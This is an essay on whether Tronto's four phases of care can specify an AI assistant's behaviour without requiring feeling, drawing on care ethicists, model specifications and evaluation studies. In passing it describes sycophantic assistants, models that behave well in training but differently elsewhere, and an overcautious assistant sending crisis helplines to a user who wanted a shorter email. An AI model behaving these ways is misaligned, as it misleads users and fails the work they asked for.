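# Can care ethics specify how an AI assistant should behave without requiring it to feel?

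## Care ethics, Tronto's four phases and alignment targets

Care ethics is a family of moral theories centred on needs, dependence and relationships between particular people. It began in the early 1980s with the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, and later writers applied it to bioethics, public policy and international relations. The political theorist Joan Tronto, one of its leading figures, divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, working to meet it, and finding out from the person in need whether the work succeeded.

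*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already list care, along with curiosity and honesty, among the traits they want a model to have. But a developer cannot work out from the word "care" alone what to train, nor can a tester work out what to look for. Tronto's phases might fill that gap. They are attractive partly because each one describes something a carer does without specifying what the carer feels.

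### What developers train an assistant toward

An assistant begins as a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further toward a behaviour or character they have chosen, called the alignment target. In 2021 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set an early target consisting of three adjectives: helpful, honest and harmless. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* calls it arguably the first public specification of a model's character.

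Alignment targets have grown a good deal since then. A specification is the written statement of an alignment target, which developers use to train and evaluate a model. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines it minimally as a description of the values and behaviour that someone intends an AI system to have. OpenAI publishes its specification as the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes one as Claude's constitution, both of them long documents. Carlsmith, who helped write the second, thinks the choice of name shouldn't matter. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's, each with a condition for when it applies and a requirement the model's reply must then meet. Anthropic relies less on rules. When it introduced a new constitution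 in January 2026, it kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise set out to explain its reasons, so that the model could apply them to unforeseen situations.

None of this affects a model until developers use the document in training. One well-known method is Constitutional AI, which *Living constitutions* (2026) summarises in two stages. First, the model criticises its own draft replies against excerpts from the written principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revised versions. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training strengthens the ones that score well. An AI applying the principles scores the replies instead of human raters, so the feedback can only be as good as that AI. Anthropic also has Claude write conversations in which the constitution might matter, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible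 replies, to train later models.

The reasons a specification gives can matter as much as the conduct it prescribes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a toy example about cheese. They trained two models on synthetic documents, each about a different specification. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, the other by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models identically on the same preferences, and each generalized along the value in its own specification. A similar ambiguity could easily arise with care, because kind replies alone may not determine whether a model learns to meet people's needs or learns sycophancy, which is pleasing or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests.

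The same document then serves as the standard for grading the model's behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's specification. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents. They generated prompts to draw out the behaviour in question and had models judge the replies. Even when each developer's own model was the judge, they found consistency gaps of up to 20% between the document, the replies and the verdicts.

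A specification describes what its writers want, and a model can fall short of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several causes. Training may lag behind a revised text or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it cannot cover every situation users bring. A model may also produce the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The specification itself can also be at fault. Xie and colleagues confirmed five places where two of OpenAI's rules, each sensible alone, cannot both be followed. For example, if a user asks for comments on broken code and wants only code back, one rule requires the model to leave the user's text alone and another requires code that runs. Another of the five concerns sycophantic reassurance, which is directly relevant to writing care into a specification.

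### From Gilligan to Tronto

Gilligan's mentor at Harvard, Lawrence Kohlberg, held that people mature morally by moving through fixed stages toward universal principles. Girls generally scored lower than boys on his scale, and Gilligan suspected that the scale was at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells the standard example, a dilemma about a man named Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. Jake, one of the children in the study, treats the case rather like a calculation in which life outranks property, so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy thinks he should not, because he might go to prison and leave his wife in fresh trouble, and she is confident that the druggist would work something out with him once he understood the situation. An answer like Amy's looks immature on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan saw in it a different and equally legitimate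 way of reasoning, which starts from responsibilities and relationships rather than rights and rules, stays with the concrete case, and treats morality as an activity more than a set of principles.

Many readers took this as proof that women have a morality of their own. Tronto (1987), in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, thought the evidence was too weak to show this. A large review of studies of moral reasoning had mostly found no difference between the sexes, although Gilligan replied that those studies tested reasoning about justice and so missed her point. Tronto also suggested that people of either sex may reason this way when they hold little power. Her evidence, which she acknowledged was circumstantial, came from interviews in which Black, Chicano and Native American speakers voiced similar concerns. She wanted philosophers to stop defending care as women's morality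 and ask whether it is a good moral theory, in which case it could be used to judge anyone's conduct.

Noddings's 1984 book *Caring* describes care from the carer's perspective, as a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring becomes engrossed in the cared-for, takes in their situation on their own terms, and sets selfish motives aside to act on their behalf. Noddings traced this motivation to a natural caring sentiment and the memory of having been cared for. She also thought that nobody can care in this full sense for everyone, least of all distant strangers, and she rejected universal principles as a way to prescribe action. Both views are a problem for a care-based assistant, which serves strangers by design and learns how to behave partly from a written document.

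Tronto's account suits the purpose better because she treats care as a social practice rather than a private relationship. For her, it is a kind of work that some people do and others avoid, often by paying or expecting someone else to do it. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) asks how anyone can tell whether a hospital or a school cares well. Families seldom discuss what their care is for, who holds power in it, or how each member likes things done, because they have learned these things over years of living together. An institution that looks after strangers has to work them out deliberately and openly. An assistant is in the same position as the institution, and its specification is one place to work them out.

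Tronto's theory rests on a definition from her 1990 essay with Berenice Fisher. They describe care as a "species activity" that includes everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. That world includes bodies, selves and the environment. Critics object that almost any human activity then counts as care. This is a practical problem for developers, because nobody can score a reply on whether it helps to repair the world. The four phases are the part of the theory detailed enough for developers to use.

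### The four phases and their qualities

Tronto pairs each phase with a moral quality that a carer needs in order to do it well.

| Phase | Quality | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Recognising that someone has a need |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Accepting that one should see to the need, and arranging to do so |
| Care-giving | Competence | Doing the actual work, well enough to meet the need |
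| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Finding out how the person experienced the care, and what they need now |

Suppose an eighty-year-old man is in a surgical ward two days after a hip operation, and his lunch has gone cold in front of him. A nurse walking past could easily assume that he isn't hungry. If she stops, sees that he is holding himself very still and recognises that something is wrong, she has begun to care about him in Tronto's sense. But she hasn't helped him yet, and with twenty minutes left in her shift, she could leave him for the next nurse. Taking care of the need means treating it as hers, which may mean staying, or telling a named colleague and making sure that the colleague has taken it on.

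The next phase is the work itself. She asks, learns that sitting up hurts, checks when he last had pain relief, gives what the doctor has prescribed, raises the bed and brings him something hot. Kindness can't replace competence here. If a warm-hearted nurse misreads the chart and doubles the dose, she has cared for him badly, and Tronto counts that as a moral failing as well as a technical one.

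Half an hour later she comes back to check on him. He tells her the pain has eased, but he hated being fed soup and would like to hold the spoon himself. She had met one need but unintentionally frustrated another. His answer gives her something new to attend to, which is why *The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the phases as a cycle.

Thanks are not enough to show how care went. The man may say he is fine because he doesn't want to be a nuisance. Tronto makes a related point about hospitals that measure patient satisfaction the way businesses measure customer satisfaction. A satisfied patient has not necessarily received adequate care, and the questionnaires she discusses go only to the patient, although a daughter at the bedside may have seen just as much. Tronto doesn't conclude that professionals should decide alone, since she sees paternalism, where carers assume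 they know better than others what those people need, as a standing danger in care. Another is parochialism, where carers favour the people closest to them.

In later texts, including the 2010 essay, Tronto calls the second phase "caring for" instead of "taking care of". The older name is less confusing, because Noddings uses "caring-for" to mean hands-on care, which is Tronto's third phase. Tronto has also added a fifth phase, "caring with", whose quality is solidarity. As Kim and colleagues explain it, both those who give care and those who receive it should have a part in deciding what care people need and how to provide it. They read this phase as describing the social conditions around the cycle rather than another step within it. It therefore bears more on who gets to write a specification than on what an assistant does in a single conversation, so the four original phases are the ones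 to try as a target.

Designers have already used the phases to find faults in technology. Kim and colleagues argue that social media stalls care at the start. People see an endless supply of suffering that nobody in particular is in a position to act on, so they become distressed and withdraw. This criticism is specific enough to suggest fixes, such as connecting users to groups that can share out responsibility. That is encouraging, though finding a fault in a platform is easier than specifying what an assistant should do next.

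### Three separate questions

Asking whether care ethics can specify an assistant's behaviour without requiring it to feel runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether Tronto's four phases can guide an assistant's behaviour at all. To write a care specification based on them, someone has to operationalize the phases, which means stating them so that an observer can score them in what the assistant does. Tronto reports a conversation with a high school teacher who said she could tell the quality of a school within ten minutes of entering the building: "you can just tell". Tronto believed her, but still wanted grounds that people without the teacher's experience could use. The writer of a care specification wants such grounds too, so that two graders reading the same transcript can agree on whether the assistant picked up a need that the user mentioned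 only in passing.

Another question is whether an assistant could follow the phases reliably without feeling anything. Felt concern is concern for someone that is consciously experienced as an emotion. Functional concern is a stable state that directs attention and choice toward someone's interests, whether or not anything is felt. Late in a double shift, the nurse may be too tired to feel much for the man with the cold lunch but still stop at his bed. But she may stop only because years of feeling for patients formed the habit. The question is at least partly empirical, and the answer depends on whether an assistant without felt concern can avoid the failure that OpenAI describes, in which good conduct in training doesn't carry over to situations unlike those seen there.

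The last question is whether the result would count as care. Philosophers disagree about how far care is a feeling, and Fisher and Tronto defined it as an activity of the human species. Someone could deny that any machine cares and still want assistants to notice needs, take responsibility for them, meet them competently and check whether the help worked. If the result isn't care, that would limit what an assistant can truthfully say about itself, but it would not invalidate the alignment target.

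A care specification has to work whether or not the model feels anything, because nobody knows whether it does. Anthropic says in its constitution that it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness, now or in the future. Developers could not tell which models a target covered if it applied only to models with feelings, and testers could not grade a reply against a target that required feelings. A care specification therefore sets requirements for what the assistant notices, takes on, does and checks, and these stay the same even if the model later turns out to have had feelings.

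## Choosing a meaning of care: feeling, attitude or practice

The writer of a care specification has to decide what "care" means before setting any requirements. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to shorten an email to her brother about looking after their father, and mentions that she has been up with him every night this month. If care is a feeling, the assistant should feel something of her exhaustion. If it is an attitude, her interests should matter to the assistant and guide what it attends to and decides. If it is a practice, the assistant should shorten the email, do something sensible about the nights, and find out whether any of it helped.

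In people, the feeling, attitude and practice of care usually occur together, so carers rarely need to tell them apart. Philosophers have tried to distinguish them, without much agreement. Chadha-Sridhar (2023), in *Care as a Thick Ethical Concept*, describes a literature still divided between care as a social practice, in which women do an unequal share of the work, and care as a moral value or ideal. Developers can't wait for that debate to end, but they can ask what each meaning would require of an assistant and whether anyone could check that the assistant met the requirement.

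### Care as a feeling

Noddings describes care as something the carer undergoes, and her central terms for it are engrossment and motivational displacement. Engrossment means receiving another person. She distinguishes this from putting oneself in their shoes, which she takes to mean collecting the facts of their situation and asking how one would feel in it. In a chapter that Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*, she recalls a lunch with a colleague she doesn't much respect. He starts talking unguardedly about his time in the wartime navy and how it led him to teaching. She knows she would have behaved differently, yet she feels what he says he felt. After that she can never be completely indifferent to him, though her professional opinion of him doesn't change.

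Motivational displacement follows, in which the carer's "motive energy flows toward the other". The carer still has to reason about what to do, and Noddings objects only if the reasoning takes over. Someone who turns another person's trouble into a problem to solve leaves out the awkward details that made it theirs. Unless the carer keeps going back to the person, she ends up caring about the problem instead. Many bad replies to the woman with the email would fit this description, such as six numbered tips for better sleep.

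It is hard to say whether Noddings requires emotion. She writes that feeling is "essentially involved" in caring, but later in the same chapter she distinguishes a receptive, feeling state of mind from an emotional one, and allows that emotion may be absent from the receptive state or that the carer may be unaware of any. She does require a quiet, absorbed, listening consciousness. For her, showing "behavioral signs" that others interpret as feeling is not the same as receiving someone. She also warns readers not to conclude that a person doesn't care because they act differently in a similar situation. A transcript therefore could not show whether an assistant has the consciousness she requires.

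Her account leaves more room for strangers than her doubts about distant people suggest. When someone needs to borrow a telephone or their car has broken down, we care for as long as the need lasts and then forget about it. Many conversations with an AI assistant also involve a stranger with a short-lived need.

Motivational displacement would be risky even in an assistant that did feel. Halwani (2003), in *Care Ethics and Virtue Ethics*, takes it to mean adopting the other person's goals. He imagines a friend whose husband has begun to abuse her verbally and psychologically. She wants to save the relationship and can't see that the situation is hopeless, so anyone who simply adopted her goal would be helping to harm her. Halwani concludes that a carer should promote only goals that are genuinely good for the person, and that care alone doesn't supply the judgement this takes. Noddings's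 wording is slightly more guarded, since she says only that the energy "perhaps" flows toward the other's ends. Still, a developer who trained an assistant to adopt its users' goals without checking whether they were good for the users would be training it to be sycophantic.

The philosopher Michael Slote also treats caring as a sentiment, and in later work he put empathy at the centre of it. In *Caring versus the Philosophers*, Slote (1999) argues that a good person is concerned directly with other people's well-being and not with whether her own conduct satisfies a rule. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a husband who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger, and who consults a moral principle to find out whether he may choose his wife. Williams concluded that the husband has "one thought too many".

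That seems to be a problem for an assistant that learns its conduct partly from a document. But Slote separates the standard by which others judge an action from the thoughts that guide the person acting. A mother who loves her two children equally doesn't need a rule about equal treatment, although an observer could hold her to one. Graders could likewise apply a care specification to an assistant whose attention stays on the user and whose replies never mention the specification. Slote still wants the standard to measure a motive, though. He also points out that telling people they ought to care doesn't make them care, and a developer shouldn't expect saying so in a specification to make an assistant care either.

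In *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*, Collins quotes a 2014 article by Virginia Held, another leading care ethicist. Held argues that a carer without empathetic awareness may not be able to meet a need in the way morality requires, and that a carer without feelings of concern may not take responsibility for it. In both cases, emotion matters because it helps the carer see better and makes them readier to act. If an assistant could notice needs and take responsibility for them without feeling emotion, Held's argument would give no further reason to require emotion.

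Held belongs only partly to the feeling camp, since she defines care as both a practice and a value. In *Values in Good Caring Relations*, Randall (2018) finds seven candidate values in Held's 2006 book, including attentiveness, responsiveness, empathy and mutual concern. Randall adds two from other writers, then cuts the list to four, keeping mutual concern but dropping empathy as a separate value. These values belong to relations between people rather than to one person's feelings, so a grader could look for some of them in a conversation. Mutual concern is awkward to apply because it seems to require real concern from the assistant and some from the user.

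### Care as an attitude

Stephanie Collins's essay, which condenses her 2015 book on care ethics, keeps caring attitudes apart from caring actions. She sets three conditions for the kind of attitude that care ethics asks people to have:

- Its object has interests, or might affect something that has interests.
- It is a positive response to those interests, such as promoting or respecting them.
- It makes the agent's "affects, desires, decisions, attention, or so on" depend partly on how well the agent thinks the holder of those interests is doing.

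Caring attitudes, in Collins's sense, include more than warmth toward a person. Someone who hates human rights abuses because of what they do to people has a caring attitude, and so does someone who cares about a medicine because patients need it.

Whether an assistant can have a caring attitude without feeling depends largely on the "or" in the last condition. If the list gives alternatives, an assistant whose attention and decisions depend on how things are going with the woman meets the condition without any affect, so functional concern would be enough. But when Collins first introduces the idea, she describes caring about something as having it matter to you, and as having your emotions, desires, decisions and attention all influenced by how it is doing. On that description, caring requires emotion. The looser reading is better supported, because she goes on to defend the formal conditions.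 However, she was writing about people, in whom attention and emotion tend to go together, so she had little need to choose between the two readings.

Collins also answers the objection that nobody can have a duty to care because people can't adopt attitudes at will. She replies that people can often bring themselves to care. They can dwell on the reasons for caring, put themselves where they will see suffering, or act as if they cared in the hope that the attitude will follow. Noddings calls acting as if one cared "very dangerous". A tired carer who does this has to watch herself in a way she wouldn't need to if she did care. Developers who train a model on examples of caring replies are relying on something like Collins's method, since they shape the conduct first and hope that a disposition follows. Noddings's warning therefore applies to them, and they have to keep checking the model.

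### Whether the attitude needs emotion

Philosophers who study caring in general, not just care ethics, disagree about whether caring belongs to the will or to the emotions. If it belongs to the will, an assistant might be able to have the attitude of caring without feeling anything.

Harry Frankfurt is the best-known defender of the view that caring is a matter of the will. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, starts with a man who has an idle wish to flick away a crumb. The man is willing to act on the wish but wouldn't mind if it vanished, so he doesn't care about the crumb. Someone who does care about a thing wants to go on wanting it, regards neglecting the desire as a lapse, and takes steps to refresh it when it fades. For Frankfurt, caring is thus a commitment that unifies a person over time, and love is a form of caring. A review of his book *The Reasons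 of Love* quotes his description of love as "a configuration of the will" that consists in practical concern for the beloved's good.

Testers could look for this sort of commitment. They could check whether, an hour after the email, when the woman has moved on to booking a train, the assistant still takes account of her lost sleep or suggests the 5:40 departure. But Frankfurt also requires that a person who cares be able to step back from her own desires and endorse or reject them. He traces this ability to a division that people make within their own consciousness, and he thinks small children and animals lack it. He grants that an insect dodging a swat behaves intelligently, constantly adjusting to the hand that pursues it, but not that it decides anything. A sceptic could easily put an AI assistant in the same class. A developer who bases care on the will rather than the emotions therefore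 still faces questions about consciousness.

Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that Frankfurt confuses willing with caring. Many subjects in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments made themselves give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, though doing so obviously disturbed them. They willed something they cared about not doing. People can also care against their will, as when a spurned parent still cares about his child but wishes he didn't. Helm's main example is Martin, an executive who realises that he is losing his family because of his career and resolves to take an interest in his son's school play and his daughter's soccer games. The resolution doesn't make him care. He will have to force himself for a good while, and his attitudes may or may not change to match.

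Helm describes caring as a pattern of emotions and desires with a common focus. Someone who cares about a goal wants it, fears threats to it, feels hopeful when it comes within reach, gets angry at people who obstruct it and is frustrated by repeated failure. The pattern has to extend to situations that haven't come up yet. Helm thinks it makes no sense to say that someone cares about a thing if nothing that happened to it would move them emotionally.

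Agnieszka Jaworska also understands caring as emotional, so she thinks small children can care even though they can't yet examine their own desires, which Frankfurt requires. She treats the emotional capacity to care as enough to give someone the full moral standing of a person, so a developer who said an assistant cared in this sense would be implying that it had that standing.

Her work also helps us understand the people an assistant helps. In *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*, Jaworska discusses a patient named Lazaroff, whose medical choice contradicted the values he had professed. She argues that a choice can go against someone's values and still be rooted in what they care about. Such a choice may deserve the strongest protection against paternalism, even though doctors may be tempted to overrule it because they think the patient isn't really exercising his autonomy.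 An assistant can act on this advice without having emotions of its own.

*Five Theses About Caring* argues instead that care is a distinct kind of psychological state, not an emotion and not reducible to desire or belief, and that some animals share it with humans. Because philosophers disagree about what caring is, a specification shouldn't depend on which account is right. A developer can still use Helm's pattern as a test by leaving out the emotions and keeping the responses, which graders could look for across many conversations. The assistant should react when something threatens the user's interests, try another way after a failure, and let the matter drop once the danger has passed. Graders can observe these responses, though on Helm's account they would be only the outward part of caring.

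### Caring for someone without caring about them

Collins's account of caring actions requires less. She proposes that an action is caring if and only if the agent performs it intending, perhaps tacitly, to at least partly fulfill interests that the agent perceives someone to have. Everything in the definition is judged from the carer's point of view, including whether the recipient has moral standing. The carer doesn't have to think of the recipient's interests in those terms, or even have a full concept of an interest. An implicit belief that the action is good for the recipient in some way is enough, so young children can look after their parents without reflecting on it.

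Collins tests the idea with the example of Frank, an old man who needs help maintaining his house. In one version, his son Sean does the work out of a deep and long-standing care for his father. In the other, a social worker named Wanda does it as a means to a paycheck. Wanda wouldn't like to see Frank hurt, but he doesn't occupy her thoughts and feelings the way he does Sean's. Collins concludes that Wanda cares for Frank despite not caring much about him.

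This means that the ultimate motive behind an assistant's actions doesn't have to be noble. A company trains the assistant and charges for its use, and whatever drives its replies may have little to do with affection for users. Its actions can still count as caring if they aim at the user's interests along the way. But suppose Wanda's employer paid her according to how cheerful Frank looked, and she told him the roof was sound when she knew it leaked. She would no longer be trying to serve an interest she perceived him to have. By Collins's definition she would have stopped caring for him in this respect, however pleased he was, and a sycophantic assistant fails to care for its user for the same reason.

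Collins still thinks Sean's help has a value for Frank that Wanda's lacks. Part of that value is practical, because a caring attitude makes Sean attend to detail and learn what his father needs. But she holds that a difference would remain even if Wanda recognised Frank's needs equally well and were just as motivated to meet them, because Sean's attitude shows that he loves his father. An assistant might do everything Wanda does at her best and still not show Frank love.

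Her other example is a boy who keeps a rock wrapped in a blanket, carries it around, and asks people to be quiet when he believes it is asleep. Collins says that he does care for the rock, though not very well, much as someone who paints an unrecognisable bird is still painting a bird. The intention makes an action caring. Its moral value also depends on how well it fulfils the recipient's interests, with needs counting for more than lesser interests. The rock has no interests, so the boy's care is worth less than it would be if there were a baby in the blanket. Collins makes a similar point about two people who each drive an injured dog to the vet. One gets there in time, and the other, caught in traffic, arrives five minutes too late. They deserve equal praise, but the first driver gave better care.

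An assistant can make the same mistake as the boy. If it treats everyone who mentions tiredness as a person in crisis, it may send the woman a list of emergency helplines when she wanted a shorter email and perhaps an idea for sharing the nights. It may well intend to help her, but it is serving an interest she doesn't have. A specification that rewarded only caring intentions would permit this. It has to score results too, or at least likely results, since a grader reading the transcript seldom learns what happened afterward. Collins similarly makes the strength of the duty to act depend on how likely the action is to fulfil the interest.

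Collins doesn't discuss the reverse case. A hospital pump that delivers pain relief on schedule meets a real need but intends nothing, so it performs no caring actions. This leaves open whether an assistant is more like the boy or the pump.

An assistant certainly does more than the pump. It can state what the woman seems to need, choose a reply on that basis, and change course when she explains that her brother lives abroad and can't take a night. If an intention is simply a state that represents an outcome and steers action toward it, this behaviour is decent evidence of a tacit intention. Collins's standard is easy to meet, but she sets it with children in mind, and children are conscious even when they aren't reflecting. Their tacit intentions don't show that a system with no experience could have one. A sceptic can add that a program trained on human writing might produce the same replies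 by imitating people who care, without aiming at anyone's good.

Better evidence would come from cases where what would help the user differs from what would please her. Suppose the woman wants to tell her brother that he has never done anything for their father, but has mentioned earlier that he pays for the day nurse. An assistant that aims at her interests should point out the contradiction, even if she clearly doesn't want to hear it. If it does so reliably, and changes its advice when the facts about her situation change but not when only her tone does, it is reasonable to say that it has, in the functional sense, the intention Collins's definition requires. A grader doesn't need to show that the intention is conscious, which nobody can currently do.

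### Care as a practice

Tronto's account emphasises what carers do and what results from it. In *Defining Care*, an excerpt from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto (2008) describes care as a practice, meaning thought and action joined and directed toward some end, rather than as a principle or an emotion. Her reasons are partly political. If care is an emotional investment, it becomes the private possession of whoever feels it and is easy to sentimentalise. Treating care as an emotion also reinforces the old belief that women are the natural carers because they are more emotional than men. Treating it as a practice requires attention to the carer's skill, the views of the person receiving care, and the people responsible for arranging it.

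Several other writers make feeling optional, at least for some kinds of care. Miller (2005) bases care on a moral duty and says this duty doesn't require carers to feel certain emotions. Halwani thinks caring usually involves emotion, but notes that people cook, clean and do the laundry for someone out of commitment, without necessarily enjoying it or wanting to. Daniel Engster, whose definition Randall discusses, defines caring as whatever we do directly to help people meet vital biological needs, develop or sustain basic capabilities such as speech and reason, and avoid harm or unwanted suffering. He wants carers to be attentive, responsive and respectful, but his definition doesn't mention their feelings.

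Randall finds Engster's definition too narrow, partly because it leaves Engster with nothing to say about the symbolic value of legalising same-sex marriage. Randall finds Fisher and Tronto's too broad, since it would cover a person who devotedly counts the blades of grass in a garden. Randall prefers Held's, which includes emotional, psychological and cultural needs alongside basic ones such as enough food to stay alive. That range seems right for an assistant too. The woman needs sleep, which Engster's definition would cover. She may also need to avoid a permanent break with her brother, which Engster's definition less clearly covers.

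Tronto calls care "both a practice and a disposition", so the carer's state of mind still matters. She describes a person who checks vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job. Tronto calls this caring work without a caring disposition, and says she will generally reserve the word "care" for cases where both are present, so Wanda might not qualify. A developer who took the four phases as a checklist of behaviours would therefore leave out part of Tronto's account.

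A disposition doesn't have to be felt, however. Tronto defines care as taking the other person's needs as the starting point. She distinguishes it from protection, which starts from the harm someone might do. An assistant that first reads every message for signs of misuse is protecting rather than caring, though this may sometimes be necessary. A steady tendency to start from the user's needs, and to stay focused on them through all four phases, is a form of functional concern. Tronto had living human beings in mind, so applying her term to an assistant stretches it slightly.

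### Practice, with functional concern behind it

Practice is the best meaning of care for a care specification, provided that it includes functional concern as the disposition behind the conduct. The four phases describe what the assistant should do. Functional concern adds the requirement that it do so consistently, even when the user never says that anything is wrong or the situation looks nothing like the training examples.

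Randall would probably object that this separates the practice of care from its values, because Randall thinks good care is impossible without values such as attentiveness and mutual concern. The objection is partly right. The specification can include attentiveness and responsiveness as things the assistant does, but it can include mutual concern only as functional concern on the assistant's side, which may be less than Randall means. The other meanings of care also have drawbacks, and those are harder for a developer to accept.

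| Meaning of care | What it demands of an assistant | Can behaviour show it? | What is lost by choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling (Noddings, Slote) | To take in the user's situation consciously, with feeling, and be moved by it | No, because an assistant without feelings could produce the same replies | Any way to grade the assistant, and any standard for one that feels nothing |
| Attitude (Collins; Frankfurt and Helm have stricter versions) | To let the user's interests steadily shape its attention and decisions; Frankfurt adds reflective commitment and Helm adds emotion | Partly, across many varied cases, for the functional version | Attention to skill, since someone can care a great deal and help badly; the stricter versions also bring back the question of consciousness |
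| Practice (Tronto, Engster) | To notice needs, take responsibility for them, meet them competently and check the result | Mostly, though graders have to infer the disposition behind it | What Sean's help gives Frank, which is evidence that someone loves him |

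## Specifying attention to needs and responsibility for them

Derek, an invented user, is fifty-three, keeps the accounts for a builders' merchant and lives with his mother, who has dementia. At ten past two on a Thursday morning he opens a writing app and asks its assistant for a polite resignation letter, effective immediately. He asked for the same letter on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, while apologising for his spelling, he mentioned that his mother gets up most nights and tries the front door. He hasn't said whether he sent either letter. A small company runs the app on a model it licenses from a larger developer, and the app stores past conversations so the assistant can refer to them.

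An assistant that only followed instructions would write the letter, probably adequately. Tronto's first two phases of care, caring about and taking care of, have to specify what else it should do.

### Noticing what the request leaves out

Clauses for attentiveness, the quality that goes with the first phase, might read like this:

- Answer the request, and check whether anything the user has said points to an important need that the request doesn't mention.
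- Give most weight to what users say about their situation, less to patterns in what they do, and least to circumstances such as the hour. Don't infer a need from someone's age, sex, nationality or diagnosis alone.
- Ask before acting on a guess if a wrong guess would cost the user something. Otherwise make the guess visible, so that the user can correct it.
- Use only information that the user would expect the assistant to use for this purpose, and don't pass it on.

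The hour is the weakest cue in Derek's case. Plenty of people are up at two in the morning because they work nights, and the app may have the wrong time zone. The repeated request is a better cue, although he may just be redrafting. His remark about his mother is the best cue, because he made it himself and it describes something that is still going on. Together the cues suggest that he is short of sleep and may be about to give up his income to get some, but this is a guess.

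Developers have started to train models to notice cues like these. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a change to the Model Spec that asks the model to pay closer attention to indirect signals of self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends this to subtle cues that build up over time. Both are about acute danger, whereas Derek's trouble is more ordinary.

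Stated facts are preferable to patterns because models can be unreliable at inferring patterns. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) scattered evidence of invented people's routines, goals and constraints across synthetic phone records, then tested whether models could piece it together. The cheaper current models, which a personal assistant might well run on, scored below 60% on tracking changes over time, inferring broader patterns and judging which actions a person's constraints allowed. Given three attempts at each case, they got all three right in fewer than 10% of cases. An assistant that inferred from its logs that Derek was exhausted might easily reach a different conclusion on a second run.

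Even a correct reading of the cues wouldn't show what Derek needs. A need is what has to change for the user's life to go tolerably well, which may differ from what the user requests. If Derek has made up his mind to resign, he needs the letter. If he wants sleep and sees resignation as the only way to get it, a period of leave, shorter hours or an alarm on the front door might serve him better. Or he may find it calming to write a letter he doesn't intend to send. He would word his request the same way in each case, so the assistant can't tell the cases apart by reading it more closely. It should write the letter in all three.

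### Scoring replies with the user in view

A grader who saw only Thursday's exchange would give the letter full marks. Researchers have measured how much this kind of grading misses, mostly in advice on health and money.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put general questions, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems that compounded one another, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 scored each reply twice for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile to consider. When o3 considered the profile, the score fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users, and held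 steady or rose for users with low vulnerability.

The same researchers tested whether it would help if users mentioned relevant facts about themselves, by adding one, three or five such facts to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores given without considering the user's situation. Yet people already seem to know which facts are relevant. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the five facts users said they would be most likely to disclose were also in the professionals' top five. So either five facts are too few or the models made poor use of them, and the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

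Those users were imaginary, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real ones in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier conversation. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated the risk of these conversations with and without a profile of the user built from the earlier ones. With the profile, the share rated high-risk was 13 to 17 percentage points higher, depending on the country. In India, it rose from 29% to 44%. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it, while only 6% to 10% of those rated high-risk became low-risk.

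The high-risk share rose most in fitness and lifestyle coaching, by 26 to 30 points, although the topic had looked like one of the safest. It rose because a diet or lifting routine that suits most people can harm someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. Whether a resignation letter is harmless also depends on who is asking for it.

Both studies used a model as judge, and neither observed whether anybody came to harm. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and their conversations end in February 2026, before the current models. The results are also an imperfect measure of attentiveness, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's profiles contain information ChatGPT could plausibly have had, and it may not have had access to all of it when it replied. They report that in the high-risk cases they read, the model often used the information it had to adjust its tone and content but not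 its caution. Still, some of the failures were probably caused by limits in the product's memory rather than by the model's inattention. Anyone grading Derek's assistant should therefore have Monday's conversation and a record of whether the model had access to it.

### Asking, inferring and leaving things alone

If the assistant wrongly guesses that Derek wants British spelling, he can fix it in a few seconds. If it guesses that he is exhausted and writes a request for leave instead of the letter he asked for, it has replaced his plan with its own, so it should ask about that rather than assume it. But answering questions takes effort, particularly at two in the morning, and if the assistant asks before writing the letter, he has to answer to get what he came for.

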